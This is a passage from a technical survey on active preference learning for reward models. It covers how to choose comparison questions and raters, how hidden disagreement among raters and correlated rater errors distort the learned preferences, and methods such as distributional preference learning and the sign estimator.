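| (0.3, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.7) | 90%, 50%, 50%, 10% | 50–50 | 0.73 bits | 0.27 bits |
| (0.3, 0.5) and (0.7, 0.5) | 90%, 90%, 10%, 10% | 50–50 | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |

All three answers are equally hard to predict, but for different reasons. The rater doesn't care about the first pair, so knowing θ would not help us predict the answer. We can't predict the answer for the third pair because we don't know θ, which makes that question worth asking. Both reasons apply to the second pair, since two of the candidates lie exactly on its boundary.

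A popular shortcut called uncertainty sampling picks the pair whose predicted answer is closest to 50–50 under the current estimate of θ. It would rank these three pairs equally. If the error rate is constant, the shortcut works better when it uses the whole posterior, because an even split then maximises the gain, as it does on the bluntness scale.

### Cheaper rules for large pools

A developer who wants an accurate estimate could choose the question expected to leave the smallest posterior variance, summed over all dimensions. This requires computing a new posterior for both possible answers to every candidate pair. With M pairs and a posterior represented by S sampled values of θ, Canal and colleagues estimate that this takes about (C + d)SM operations per question, where C is the number of operations needed to draw one sample. Choosing by information gain takes about dSM operations,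 because the same samples can be used for all the pairs.

They propose two approximations. The first favours pairs whose predicted answer is close to 50–50 and whose boundary cuts across a direction in which the posterior is wide. Its score is

k√(aᵀΣa) − λ|P − ½|,

where P is the predicted probability of one of the answers, Σ is the posterior's covariance matrix, a is twice the difference between the two replies' positions, and k measures how reliably raters judge the pair. The developer sets the weight λ. The quantity aᵀΣa is the variance of θ at right angles to the cut, scaled by the gap between the replies. It is zero for the two replies that differ only in their greeting, so the score doesn't mistake indifference for a good question. It also favours widely separated replies, which is reasonable only if people can still compare them. Canal and colleagues therefore tested three versions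 of k, one constant and two that fall as the gap grows.

The first approximation takes about as much computation as information gain. The second replaces |P − ½| with the distance from the boundary to the posterior mean. Once the mean and covariance are known, this distance can be computed without samples, so the whole calculation takes about d²(S + M) operations. With d = 4 dimensions, S = 1,000 samples and 200 replies, which form M = 19,900 pairs, information gain takes about 80 million operations per question and the second approximation about 330,000, ignoring constants. A boundary through the mean doesn't always split the posterior evenly, but when the posterior is wide relative to the rater's noise, the predicted probability of each answer stays within about 14 percentage points of 50%.

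Optimal design comes from classical statistics. For a model with weights, it summarises the questions so far in an information matrix

J = Σ P(1 − P) zzᵀ,

where z is again the difference between two replies' ratings. The D-optimal rule picks the pair that most increases the determinant of J. Adding a pair multiplies the determinant by 1 + P(1 − P) zᵀJ⁻¹z. The term zᵀJ⁻¹z is the variance of the estimated difference in score between the two replies, and P(1 − P) reduces the pair's value if its answer is nearly certain. So the rule looks for a pair whose score difference is still poorly known and whose answer could go either way.

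A large determinant means that the plausible values of θ occupy a small volume, but the error can still be large. For example, a posterior with standard deviations of 0.001 for detail and 0.3 for bluntness has the same volume as one with 0.017 for both, but its typical error is about twelve times as large. Canal and colleagues prove that their first approximation shrinks the volume efficiently, but leave a matching guarantee for the error to future work. A developer can avoid the problem by checking the widest direction of the posterior as well as its volume.

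### Choosing for the decision at stake

Sometimes a rough estimate of θ is enough. If a hospital's system offers only three styles, at bluntness 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, it only needs to determine whether θ is below 0.35, above 0.65 or in between. Once the posterior lies well inside 0.4 to 0.6, the choice is settled, and further questions about bluntness are unnecessary. If the system can't vary the amount of detail, questions about detail are useful only where they help to interpret other answers.

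*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) applies this idea to reward models. The goal is to correctly predict the better reply in every pair of a given set, so only the sign of θ · z is needed for each pair. Suppose the current estimates are as follows.

| Pair | Estimated difference in score | Half-width of its confidence interval | Half-width minus estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
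| A | 3.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

A rule that picks the widest interval selects A, even though A's interval runs from 1 to 5, so its sign is already clear. Uncertainty sampling selects C, where little uncertainty is left to remove. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule uses the last column, which shows how far each interval must shrink before it excludes zero, and selects B.

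The greedy rule can need far fewer answers than a rule based on width. In the paper's example, all but one of d unrelated pairs have a score difference of 1, and the remaining pair has a difference of ε. The width rule spreads its questions almost evenly and needs a number of answers proportional to d/ε², while the greedy rule needs about d + 1/ε². For d = 20 and ε = 0.1, that is 2,000 answers versus 120, ignoring constants and logarithms.

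Zhao and Jun's second algorithm chooses what share of the questions each pair should receive, and comes with a guarantee that depends on the particular problem. Its difficulty is

ρ* = min over allocations of max over pairs of zᵀJ⁻¹z / (θ · z)²,

with J calculated for the allocation. Pairs with small score differences dominate, since the difference is squared. The number of answers is at most proportional to ρ*, multiplied by logarithmic factors, plus terms for getting started. They also prove a lower limit for any method. If raters are never more than 88% accurate on any pair, ρ* is at most about 1.2 times the corresponding quantity in that limit, but if accuracy can reach 99.3% the factor rises to 19. Earlier guarantees for this kind of problem covered only the worst case, so they could not show that an easy set of pairs needs fewer answers.

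Aiming to get every pair right means using most of the budget on near-ties, where choosing the wrong reply does the least harm. Zhao and Jun argue that a reward model should capture fine differences as well as pick a winner. But a developer who only wants to serve the best reply to each prompt, or who can accept either of two nearly equal replies, should choose a less demanding aim.

### Asking in batches

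Annotators usually work in parallel, so the developer has to choose many questions before seeing any answers. Taking the highest-scoring questions is a mistake, because they may all test the same thing. In the example with four candidates, asking the question that tests bluntness gains 0.53 bits, and asking it twice gains 0.74 bits in total. Asking it once, together with a similar question that tests detail, gains 1.06 bits.

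To avoid redundant questions in a batch, developers can choose one question, rescore the others as if it had already been asked, and repeat until the batch is full. This is easy with the D-optimal rule, because J depends on the pairs and the current estimate of θ but not on future answers. Calculating the joint information gain is harder, because a batch of ten questions has 1,024 possible sets of answers and a batch of 50 has about 10¹⁵, so developers have to sample or approximate.

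In each round, Zhao and Jun's second algorithm fixes the allocation, then collects the answers and drops pairs whose better reply is no longer in doubt. Their confidence bound is valid only if the questions don't depend on the answers used in the final estimate. The theoretical version therefore repeats the whole list of questions from its main rounds at the end and estimates θ from the second set of answers. The version they tested keeps all the answers and repeats no questions, so the proof does not fully cover it.

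### What the experiments found

The table lists the tests of these methods. All of them compare ways of choosing questions except Jamieson and Nowak's, which has no random baseline.

| Study | Who answered | Number of answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canal and colleagues | Simulated raters | 80 per search, 50 searches per method | Lower error than random pairs and two older adaptive methods |
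| Oh and colleagues | Simulated users | About 20 to 40 per user | Better than random pairs in 75.7% of comparisons between the resulting replies |
| Zhao and Jun, real data | People, whose answers already existed | Batches of 50, 50 runs | Higher accuracy than random pairs and four adaptive rules |
| Zhao and Jun, synthetic data | Simulated raters | Up to 20,000 for 100 pairs | More pairs settled than with any of the same five methods |
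| Melikidze and colleagues | An AI judge | One comparison per prompt | Better trained models than with fixed rules, including random pairs |
| Jamieson and Nowak | People, whose answers already existed | About 700 to 900 of some 4,900 pairs | 29% to 31% of pairs in the wrong order |

Canal and colleagues searched a four-dimensional map of 10,000 foods for simulated people's tastes. Information gain and its two approximations did about equally well, and all three clearly beat choosing questions at random. The methods ranked the same when the simulated noise followed a normal curve but the algorithms assumed a logistic one. Each search used 80 answers, not counting the 958,479 human similarity judgments used to build the map. The same map can be used for any number of people, but about 12,000 people would have to use it before building it took fewer judgments per person than the 80 answers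 in each search.

A map also limits the accuracy that any choice of questions can reach. For human judgments of how similar 100 sounds are, even the best map in two or three dimensions failed to match 21% to 23% of the judgments. Jamieson and Nowak's method used answers about 14.5% of the pairs in two dimensions and 18.5% in three, and its mismatch rate was 8 percentage points higher than the best map's. More answers could have reduced this 8-point difference, but reducing the remaining mismatch would have required a better map.

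On preferences that Anthropic had already collected from people, Zhao and Jun's greedy rule was the most accurate throughout. The D-optimal rule did well early on and then stopped improving, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and nearly caught up. This is consistent with the greedy rule's formula, which combines the width used by the D-optimal rule with the closeness to zero used by uncertainty sampling. Zhao and Jun then used the reward models to pick the best of eight replies to each of 1,000 prompts, and had two other reward models judge the choices. The greedy rule did better than all five alternatives, but some of the differences were within the margin of error, and its advantage over the D-optimal rule was among the smaller ones.

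Melikidze and colleagues collected answers to train better models, not to measure a value. For each prompt, 30 language models wrote replies, and an ensemble of small networks predicted each reply's score along with its uncertainty. The two most successful rules selected pairs with a large predicted gap in quality, and outperformed established rules, including one that picks the pair whose outcome is most uncertain. Pairs with a large gap have fairly predictable answers, so they add little information about θ. They apparently make good training examples because they show the model a clear contrast. The best questions for measuring a value may therefore be poor ones for training a model, and vice versa.

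### Where random choice did as well

In the same experiments by Canal and colleagues, choosing pairs at random did better than both older adaptive methods, one of which was adapted from Jamieson and Nowak's ranking procedure. Neither adaptive method accounts for noise when choosing questions. The ranking procedure also repeats each question and can't undo a wrong majority, while the random method updated a full posterior. The comparison therefore shows that how a method uses answers can matter more than how it chooses questions, but not that random questions are better in themselves.

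Oh and colleagues separated the effect of question choice from the effect of the update rule. They combined adaptive or random choice with either an ordinary logistic update or a modified one, which treats every answer as a vote with a fixed error rate. In each comparison, the simulated user's preferred reply came from one of the two methods.

| Comparison | Share won by the first |
|---|---|
| Adaptive, modified against random, modified | 75.7% |
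| Adaptive, ordinary against random, ordinary | 47.6% |
| Random, modified against random, ordinary | 59.0% |
| Adaptive, modified against random, ordinary | 82.4% |

With the ordinary update, adaptive choice brought no benefit. One reason is that the update could be biased. Suppose that a user weighs helpfulness at 0.6 and humour at 0.4, and that one reply is a point more helpful and the other a point funnier. If the log-odds of choosing the more helpful reply are five times the difference in score, they equal 5 × 0.2 = 1, and the user picks that reply 73% of the time. A model that assumes a multiplier of 1 can match this rate only with weights of 1 for helpfulness and 0 for humour. Better questions don't help if the update infers the wrong weights from the answers. Oh and colleagues prove that, with random questions, the ordinary update's estimate may never converge to the true weights.

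The selection rule may have contributed. It chooses pairs whose predicted answers are close to evenly split, which is the right criterion when the error rate is fixed. Under a logistic curve, two almost identical replies also produce an even split, as in the first row of the table of information gains. If the ordinary version scored pairs with that curve, it would have favoured questions that users could only answer by guessing. All these figures come from simulated users with a few chosen sets of weights, over five random seeds.

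Uncertainty sampling did worst in Zhao and Jun's synthetic test, well behind random choice. The 100 pairs varied in 15 dimensions, but the 40 hardest all involved the same combination of two directions or one close to it. Uncertainty sampling kept choosing these pairs, which gave little information about the other directions, so its confidence intervals for many easy pairs stayed wide. The test counted a pair as settled when its interval excluded zero, which measures confidence rather than accuracy. On the human data, where the pairs were not built to share a direction, uncertainty sampling eventually did almost as well as the best method.

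These cases suggest that adaptive choice helps when the selection rule distinguishes a rater's indifference from uncertainty about θ, and when the update can recover from errors. How many questions it saves depends on how many random questions would provide little information. Early in a search, the region where θ may lie is wide and most questions divide it, so random pairs do nearly as well. The advantage grows as the region shrinks. It is smaller with noisy raters, because the region shrinks slowly and questions that divide the space far from it still provide some information. A developer who can collect only a few answers per person, or who needs only a rough estimate, may gain little from adaptive choice.

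None of these experiments chose questions adaptively while people were answering. Simulated raters don't tire, or become careless after the long run of close calls that an efficient search produces. A developer can test whether real raters do by choosing a tenth of the questions at random and asking them of the same raters in the same sessions. If the estimate from the adaptive questions predicts those answers worse than its error model implies, either the error model is wrong or the hard questions have changed how people answer.

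## Choosing whom to ask when raters differ in skill or in values

The methods so far choose the question and leave the choice of rater to chance. A developer who knows something about each rater can choose both. If all raters share one θ, they differ only in skill, and the aim is to get the most information for the money. If their values differ, the choice of raters also affects which θ the search finds.

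### Paying for accuracy

Information gain applies to a query and a rater together. For query q and rater j, it is

gain(q, j) = H(Y_j) − H(Y_j | θ),

where Y_j is the answer that rater j's own error model predicts. If raters charge different fees, a simple rule is to choose the query and rater with the most bits per dollar.

Suppose that a specialist has a constant error rate of 0.1 and charges ten dollars an answer, while a crowd worker has an error rate of 0.3 and charges one dollar. A question at the median gains 0.531 bits from the specialist and 0.119 from the crowd worker, so the specialist's answer provides about 4.5 times as much information for ten times the price. At the capacity limit, ten bits cost about $190 from specialists and $84 from crowd workers. If the crowd workers' error rate were 0.4, ten bits from them would cost $344, and specialists would be the better buy. These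 costs assume independent errors. That assumption matters more for the crowd, because its cheap answers help only if the mistakes cancel.

When each rater has a constant error rate, the more accurate rater is at least as informative on every question. Reversing a random quarter of the specialist's answers would raise their error rate from 0.1 to 0.3. The crowd worker's answers are equivalent to these altered answers, and random reversals can't add information.

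### When a less consistent rater is more informative

Under the logistic model, however, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) report in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* that asking a less consistent rater is often more informative. Suppose we already know that option A is better than option B. A perfectly consistent rater will always choose A, so we learn nothing new from the answer. A less consistent rater sometimes chooses B, and does so more often when the two are close, so we can use how often this happens to estimate how far apart the options are.

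The table shows how this works on the bluntness scale, for one question with its midpoint at 0.5. In the second column, θ is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6, so we need to learn which side of the midpoint it is on. In the third, θ is equally likely to be 0.55 or 0.7, so we already know it is above the midpoint and need to learn how far above.

| Rater's slope k | Bits gained about the side | Bits gained about the distance |
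|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| 40 | 0.87 | 0.06 |
| 200 | 1.00 | almost 0 |

The reported result is therefore correct under this model. For a fixed question, the information k²P(1 − P) is greatest when the slope times the distance is about 2.4, so the best rater to ask is one who gets that question right about 92% of the time.

However, this result holds only when the developer can't change the question. If θ is either 0.55 or 0.7, a developer can move the midpoint to 0.625, and one answer from the rater with slope 200 is then enough to tell which. The same reasoning applies generally in Thurstone's model, where a rater whose impressions have a spread of 0.17 answers exactly like one with a spread of 0.1 whose midpoints are secretly shifted at random, with a standard deviation of about 0.14. The best midpoint for the steadier rater must be at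 least as informative as this random mixture of midpoints, so the steadier rater is never the worse choice when the developer can choose any midpoint. The steadier rater can be the worse choice when the developer has a fixed stock of pairs, or draws pairs at random, as Barnett and colleagues did to isolate the effect of choosing the rater.

The estimated distance also depends on the error model. An incorrect slope distorts the distance even when it leaves the order correct. If the mistakes are slips of the finger, their frequency doesn't depend on distance at all, and a developer who reads that frequency as closeness will get a precise but meaningless number. Barnett and colleagues assume that each rater's slope is known and constant, and acknowledge that their model leaves out systematic biases.

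Their experiment simulated 21 raters who compared restaurants by cleanliness, spiciness and whether they catered for vegans. At each of 100 steps, the algorithm drew a random pair to compare and chose the rater whose answer was expected to make the posterior most accurate. One of its two measures of accuracy was expected log loss, which is the posterior's expected entropy, so minimising it maximises information gain. The algorithm did better than choosing raters at random or always asking the most consistent one. It began with consistent raters, whose answers quickly establish the order, and moved to less consistent ones as the posterior narrowed.

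But the simulated raters were far more accurate than people. Restaurant scores typically differed by about 30 points, and the slopes ran from 0 to 4 per point in steps of 0.2. Even a rater with a slope of 0.2, the lowest above zero, would be right about 99.8% of the time on a typical pair. Real raters are usually noisy enough already, and in the table above slope 20 beats slope 10 on both questions. A developer choosing between two ordinary raters at the same price should normally ask the more consistent one.

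### Active Teacher Selection

Barnett and colleagues' rule looks one question ahead and treats learning as the only aim. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2026), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, study a system that must act while it learns. They call the problem a hidden utility bandit. It has three parts:

- items, whose utilities are hidden from the system;
- arms, which are actions that each produce items at unknown rates;
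- teachers, who share one utility function but have different slopes and fees.

At each step, the system either pulls an arm or asks a teacher. If it pulls an arm, it sees which item comes out and receives the item's utility, but never observes that utility. If it asks a teacher, it pays the fee and gets a comparison of two randomly drawn items. The goal is to maximise total utility minus fees, with later steps counting for less.

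Active Teacher Selection (ATS) keeps a posterior over the utilities and the arms' rates. Before each step, it simulates many possible futures from this posterior and picks the action that does best on average. A question is worth its fee only if the answer might change which arm ATS pulls later.

In the main experiment, a simulated system recommended one of three conferences to a student, or asked one of three professors which of two types of paper was more relevant. Each algorithm ran 25 times on each of 20 problems, for 1,000 steps per run. The baselines asked one fixed professor at random intervals for 50, 100 or 200 steps, then stopped learning. ATS earned the most discounted reward and learned the utilities most accurately. A version that chose when to ask, but not whom, typically failed to identify the best conference.

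The professors' slopes make this comparison less impressive. They were 0, 0.01 and 50 per point of relevance, so one professor guessed and another was almost perfect. The baselines used the professor with slope 0.01, who would pick the better type of paper only 52% of the time even if it were 8 points more relevant. Freedman and colleagues suggest that this professor can sometimes be the most informative, because mistakes show how large the difference in relevance is. In their example, the best recommendation depends on whether one type of paper scores 8 or 6. At a slope of 0.01, reaching odds of 100 to 1 between those scores would take about 90,000 answers. ATS probably won because it could avoid bad professors and ask at useful times, not because it learned much from their errors.

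A second application, to vaccine trials, replaced the teachers with a symptom survey and two kinds of COVID-19 test. ATS found the best vaccine with few expensive tests, but a baseline that vaccinated at random and never tested earned slightly more reward. That baseline did not identify which vaccine worked, so a developer who needs to know this afterwards has to include that knowledge in the objective.

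ATS also needs the teachers' slopes. Freedman and colleagues estimate them by giving all teachers the same pair, and report a mean squared error of 0.061 in simulation. That is a typical error of about 0.25, when the better teacher's slope was 1 and the worse one's was 0.01. An error of that size could make an almost random teacher look moderately useful.

### Choosing the question and the rater together

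A rater may be good at one kind of question and poor at another. Suppose the posterior has a standard deviation of 0.05 for bluntness and 0.1 for detail. A nurse has a slope of 20 on bluntness and 5 on detail, and a statistician has slopes of 5 and 15. For questions at the centre of the posterior, the gain is approximately ½ log₂(1 + k²σ²/4) bits, where k is the slope and σ is the standard deviation.

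| Rater | Question about bluntness | Question about detail |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 0.16 bits | 0.04 bits |
| Statistician | 0.01 bits | 0.32 bits |

The nurse has the higher average slope, so a developer who chose the rater first would pick the nurse and gain at most 0.16 bits. Choosing the rater and question together would lead the developer to pick the statistician and the question about detail, and gain twice as much. If the statistician charges more than twice the nurse's fee, asking the nurse the question about bluntness gives more information for the money.

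Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, frame this as a search for the query-rater pair with the highest score, which can be information gain, posterior variance or a measure from optimal design. They note that most methods treat each rater's reliability as constant across contexts. One exception is dual active learning, which lets reliability vary between types of conversation and chooses conversations and raters together by the D-optimal rule. But a developer then has to estimate many more slopes, each from fewer answers.

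All these methods assume that raters share one θ. If a developer estimates skill from agreement with other raters, people with minority values will look unskilled, and the algorithm will stop asking them. Freedman and colleagues warn that estimated slopes could correlate with education or cultural background, so choosing raters by slope could exclude important perspectives.

### Two groups and one search

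Suppose 60% of raters have θ = 0.3, the other 40% have θ = 0.9, and nobody makes mistakes. A pooled search sends each query to a randomly chosen rater and treats the answers as coming from one person. At every midpoint between 0.3 and 0.9, about 60% choose the softer reply, which pushes the search down. Below 0.3, everyone chooses the blunter reply, which pushes it back up. The search settles at 0.3, the population's median, while the mean is 0.54.

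A developer who assumes one shared θ would treat the minority's answers as errors, at a rate of 40%. The formula in "Working out how many noisy answers are needed" gives about 450 answers for that error rate on a scale of 1,024 steps. The developer would use all of them to locate the majority's preference more precisely.

Rater error can also move the result. If everyone answers with a logistic slope of 10, the pooled answers split evenly at a midpoint of about 0.46. The search settles there, although neither group holds that value and it is neither the mean nor the median. Members of the majority are often unsure about midpoints a little above 0.3, while the minority is almost unanimous there, so the minority has influence out of proportion to its size.

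### Separating error from disagreement

Single anonymous answers cannot generally separate noise from differences in values. For example, suppose everybody in one population has θ = 0.5 and answers with a logistic slope of 10. In another, nobody makes mistakes, but people's values follow a logistic distribution centred on 0.5 with a scale of 0.1 (about 1% of them lie beyond the ends of the bluntness scale). The share who pick the blunter reply is the same in both populations at every midpoint, so more anonymous answers would measure that share more precisely but would not distinguish the populations.

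Asking the same person twice separates rater error from real disagreement. In the earlier two-group example, with a midpoint of 0.6 and a constant error rate of 0.1 for each rater, the blunter reply gets 42% of the votes. If everyone shared one θ and the whole minority vote were error, two answers from the same rater would match 51% of the time. They actually match 82% of the time, which implies an error rate of 0.1. Correcting the 42% for those errors gives a true minority of (0.42 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.2) = 40%.

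The check requires only one more question per rater. With 30 raters, the developer should expect about 25 matching pairs of answers if the groups have different values and about 15 if the vote is all error. As in any repeated test, the second question should use new replies with the same midpoint, and a persistent error can still be mistaken for a value.

We can estimate the mean on the bluntness scale from anonymous answers, but not the spread. If each rater gets one midpoint drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the chance of choosing the blunter reply is the rater's θ. The share of blunter choices therefore estimates the population mean, which is 0.54 here, with a standard error of about 0.025 for 400 raters. Symmetric errors don't bias this estimate if they rarely carry a rater past the ends of the scale. An adaptive search can't estimate the mean this way because it concentrates its questions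 around 0.3, and almost none of them show how far away the minority is.

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues) reports a similar result for several dimensions. If each person's utility is a weighted sum of an option's features and the questions point in random directions, one comparison per person is enough to find the option with the highest average utility.

### What a reward model learns from hidden differences

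Most reward models have no such safeguard and fit one score per reply to everybody's pooled answers. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the answers but isn't given to the model, such as the rater's identity or the instructions the rater received.

They prove that standard Bradley-Terry training ranks the options by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores an option by its average chance of beating the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a model flexible enough to give each option any score. The table applies the rule to five replies and the two groups, assuming raters make no errors. A lower squared distance means a reply is closer to what people want on average.

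| Bluntness of reply | Share of comparisons won | Average squared distance from θ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.375 | 0.280 |
| 0.3 | 0.700 | 0.144 |
| 0.5 | 0.575 | 0.088 |
| 0.7 | 0.450 | 0.112 |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.216 |

The Borda count ranks 0.3 first, while average squared distance favours 0.5. They differ because the Borda count effectively uses an option's percentile in each rater's own ranking, not how much the rater likes it. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students about college. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about grants for poorer students. If 80% of customers lose one point from reading about the grants and 20% gain ten, including the information raises average utility by 1.2 points, but 80% of customers would vote against it.

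If the gain were two points instead of ten, the votes would be the same but the average would fall by 0.4, so no algorithm can distinguish the two cases using only the votes. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that, without further assumptions, even unlimited anonymous comparisons are not always enough to recover the ranking by average utility. Ge and colleagues can recover it because they restrict the form of people's utilities and draw questions in random directions.

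The problem is smaller when hidden context works like ordinary noise. If the deviations of each option's utility from its average are independent and have the same distribution for all options, the Borda count generally gives the same ranking as average utility. Differences in values usually violate the independence assumption, because a rater who dislikes one blunt reply tends to dislike the others too.

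The Borda count can also reward dishonest answers. In the table, the minority prefers the reply at 0.5 to the one at 0.3. If its members answered as though 0.5 were their favourite and 0.3 their least favourite, the reply at 0.5 would win 77.5% of its comparisons and take first place, while the reply at 0.3 would win 60%.

### The sign estimator

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) analyzes the same failure in terms of the weight each rater receives. When features are normally distributed, standard training recovers a weighted average of people's preferences. Each person's weight is proportional to the average of P(1 − P) over the questions, where P is their chance of picking a given option, so people with the clearest opinions count least. P(1 − P) is 0.24 for someone who chooses one side 60% of the time, but only 0.0475 for someone who chooses it 95% of the time.

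Their correction, the sign estimator, changes the standard training objective from matching the size of each majority to predicting only which option the majority prefers. If people's utilities are distributed symmetrically around the average, the majority favours the option with the higher average utility in every pair. The size of the majority is misleading because it depends on both how much better an option is and how much people disagree.

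The symmetry assumption fails for the two groups. They differ in size, and their values lie 0.24 below the mean and 0.36 above it, so following the majority still leads to 0.3 if nobody errs. With a 50–50 split and symmetric rater error, the assumption would hold, and the majority would change sides at the mean of 0.6. Aouad and colleagues show standard training failing on another lopsided population, where 70% slightly prefer one option and 30% strongly prefer the other. With preference strengths of 1 and 10, the first option gets about 51% of the votes although its average utility is much lower. The sign estimator would also choose the first option, because it follows the same majority.

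In the experiment, GPT-4o-mini played 200 personas based on summaries of real people's survey answers. The personas judged 43,834 pairs of chatbot replies, and the researchers fitted a preference vector to each persona. With 200,000 training answers, the sign estimator reduced the angle between the learned and true average preferences from 63° to 41°. Its learned model disagreed with the true average on about 8% of pairs, compared with 12% to 13% for standard training. The sign estimator also did better than a method that tracked raters and sorted them into two, three or five groups.

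These personas weren't perfectly symmetric, so the estimator tolerates some violation of its assumption. But one language model played all of them, and their probabilities of choosing a reply differed by only 10 percentage points on average. A real population with a large, distinct minority would be a harder test. The guaranteed error bound also shrinks slowly, since halving it takes roughly eight times as many answers.

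### Reporting a distribution

No single number describes the two groups well. A reply at 0.3 is exactly what the majority prefers but gives no weight to everyone else's preferences, while one at 0.54 minimises the average squared distance but is nobody's first choice. If the hospital wants to protect whoever is worst off, it should choose 0.6, which is equally far from both groups. If it can ask each patient, it should offer both 0.3 and 0.9. A developer who reports "60% near 0.3 and 40% near 0.9", rather than only 0.3, leaves the hospital free to choose any of these options.

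Siththaranjan and colleagues developed distributional preference learning, which trains a reward model to output a distribution of utilities for each reply. One version gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and predicts that reply a beats reply b with probability Φ((μ_a − μ_b)/√(σ_a² + σ_b²)). They tested it on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without labelling which criterion each rater had used. The replies themselves explained 89% of the variation for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the combined data, a sign that the model lacked information that affected the ratings.

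They then used the spread to make the reward model more cautious. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful behaviour, a standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful reply higher 25% of the time. That fell to 13% with another version of their method, which scored each reply by the bottom 1% of its range. That version's accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model.

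Both differences in values and inconsistent raters can produce this spread. The method also treats the utilities of the two replies as independent, even though the same person judged both. A developer still needs several answers from each person to tell a hospital that its patients hold different values.

Ge and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, a developer can in principle recover the whole distribution of utilities by asking each person two questions. With one question each, a population in which everyone has a utility of 0 looks the same as one split evenly between +1 and −1. Asking each person more questions reduces the number of people needed. For example, the third moment measures how lopsided the distribution is. In their bound for estimating it in d dimensions, the number of people grows as d¹¹ with two questions each, but only as d with three. A lopsided distribution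 is also a sign that the sign estimator's symmetry assumption has failed.

### Few raters with many questions, or many with few

Zhang and Conitzer (2019), in *A PAC Framework for Aggregating Agents' Judgments*, ask how to divide a budget between raters and questions. PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning is a framework for working out how much data a learner needs. They assume that there is one correct rule for judging cases, and that each rater independently holds a distorted version of it and applies that version to every question. They say that someone who doubts that a correct moral rule exists can treat it as a useful fiction.

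They find that one question per rater can be enough, provided there are enough raters and the distorted versions are closer on average to the correct rule than to any other. But the developer needs a minimum number of raters however many questions each one answers, because more questions only measure the same few distortions more precisely.

In one of Zhang and Conitzer's examples, the rule consists of n yes-or-no judgments, and each rater replaces a share η of them with coin flips. The required number of raters is proportional to ln(n/δ)/(1 − η)², where δ is the acceptable chance of failure, and about n times as many answers are enough. With 20 judgments, η = 0.5 and δ = 1%, that means about 30 raters and 600 answers, ignoring constants. They prove that no method can work with fewer raters, up to a constant factor, even if it knows all of every rater's judgments. They also find that learning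 each rater's rule separately and then taking a vote can require far more answers than pooling the raters' answers.

A similar trade-off applies to the bluntness scale. Suppose that individual values have a standard deviation τ around the population mean, and that one well-placed answer measures a rater's θ with variance v. With m raters and ℓ questions each, the variance of the estimated mean is approximately

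τ²/m + v/(mℓ).

With τ = 0.1 and a slope of 10, v is about 0.04. The table divides 100 answers in different ways.

| Raters | Questions each | Approximate standard error of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.022 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.024 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.037 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.073 |

The figure for 100 raters is slightly optimistic, since the developer can't place a single question at a new rater's indifference point. Even so, more raters clearly give a better estimate of the population than more questions. With only two raters, the standard error would stay above 0.07 however many questions they answered.

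The cost of recruiting and training raters can change the best split between more raters and more questions per rater. If preparing a rater costs r dollars and each answer costs c, the best number of questions per rater is √(rv/(cτ²)). With $20 for preparation and $1 per answer, that is about nine. When values vary more across the population, each rater should answer fewer questions, because the money is better spent on asking more people.

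If preparation costs little, asking each rater two questions is a good default. Asking 50 people twice gives a standard error only about a tenth higher than asking 100 people once, and it lets the developer check whether a divided vote comes from careless raters or from people who want different things.

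## Allowing for errors that raters share

Asking many people a few questions each works well if their mistakes are independent. But raters who learned from the same manual, or who all like longer replies, tend to make mistakes on the same questions. This makes their average less precise than the average of the same number of independent raters. If they all err in the same direction, the average is also biased.

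### The effective number of raters

Suppose that each of n raters gives an estimate of θ. The errors have variance σ², and any two raters' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the average is a sum of n terms for single raters, each equal to σ²/n², and n(n − 1) terms for pairs, each equal to ρσ²/n². Together they make

σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

The average of k independent raters has variance σ²/k. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of raters:

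k = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0.2, 25 raters are worth about 4.3 independent ones. As n grows, k approaches 1/ρ, so no number of these raters is worth more than five independent ones. Even a small correlation matters in a large group. With ρ = 0.01, 100 raters are worth about 50 independent ones.

Correlated raters often come in clusters. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) considers 1,000 raters in five clusters of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 inside each cluster and none between clusters. These 1,000 raters are equivalent to about 48 independent raters. If each cluster is a pool of raters who share recruitment, instructions or working conditions, doubling the size of all five pools would add the equivalent of only about one independent rater, while adding a sixth pool of 200 would add nearly ten.

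Some of the measured correlation between raters' errors may come from question difficulty alone. Suppose raters err on 10% of easy questions and 50% of questions at their indifference point, and a test contains equal numbers of each. Two raters who err independently on every question still show an error correlation of 0.19 over the whole test, because both err more often on the hard questions. The logistic model already accounts for this, so a developer who uses it should count only the correlation that remains among questions of similar difficulty.

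### Lost precision and a shifted average

The formula covers only the loss of precision, not bias. To separate the two, we can split each rater's error on each question into three parts: a shift b that is the same for every rater and question, a part u that all raters share on one question but that varies between questions, and a part e that is specific to one rater's answer to one question. A general liking for gentle replies contributes to b, and a misleading phrase in one reply contributes to u.

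In the table, b is 0.1. The standard deviation of u and e together is also 0.1, and u accounts for a fifth of the variance, so ρ = 0.2.

| Raters | Questions | Standard deviation of the average | Typical total error, including b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.141 |
| 25 | 1 | 0.048 | 0.111 |
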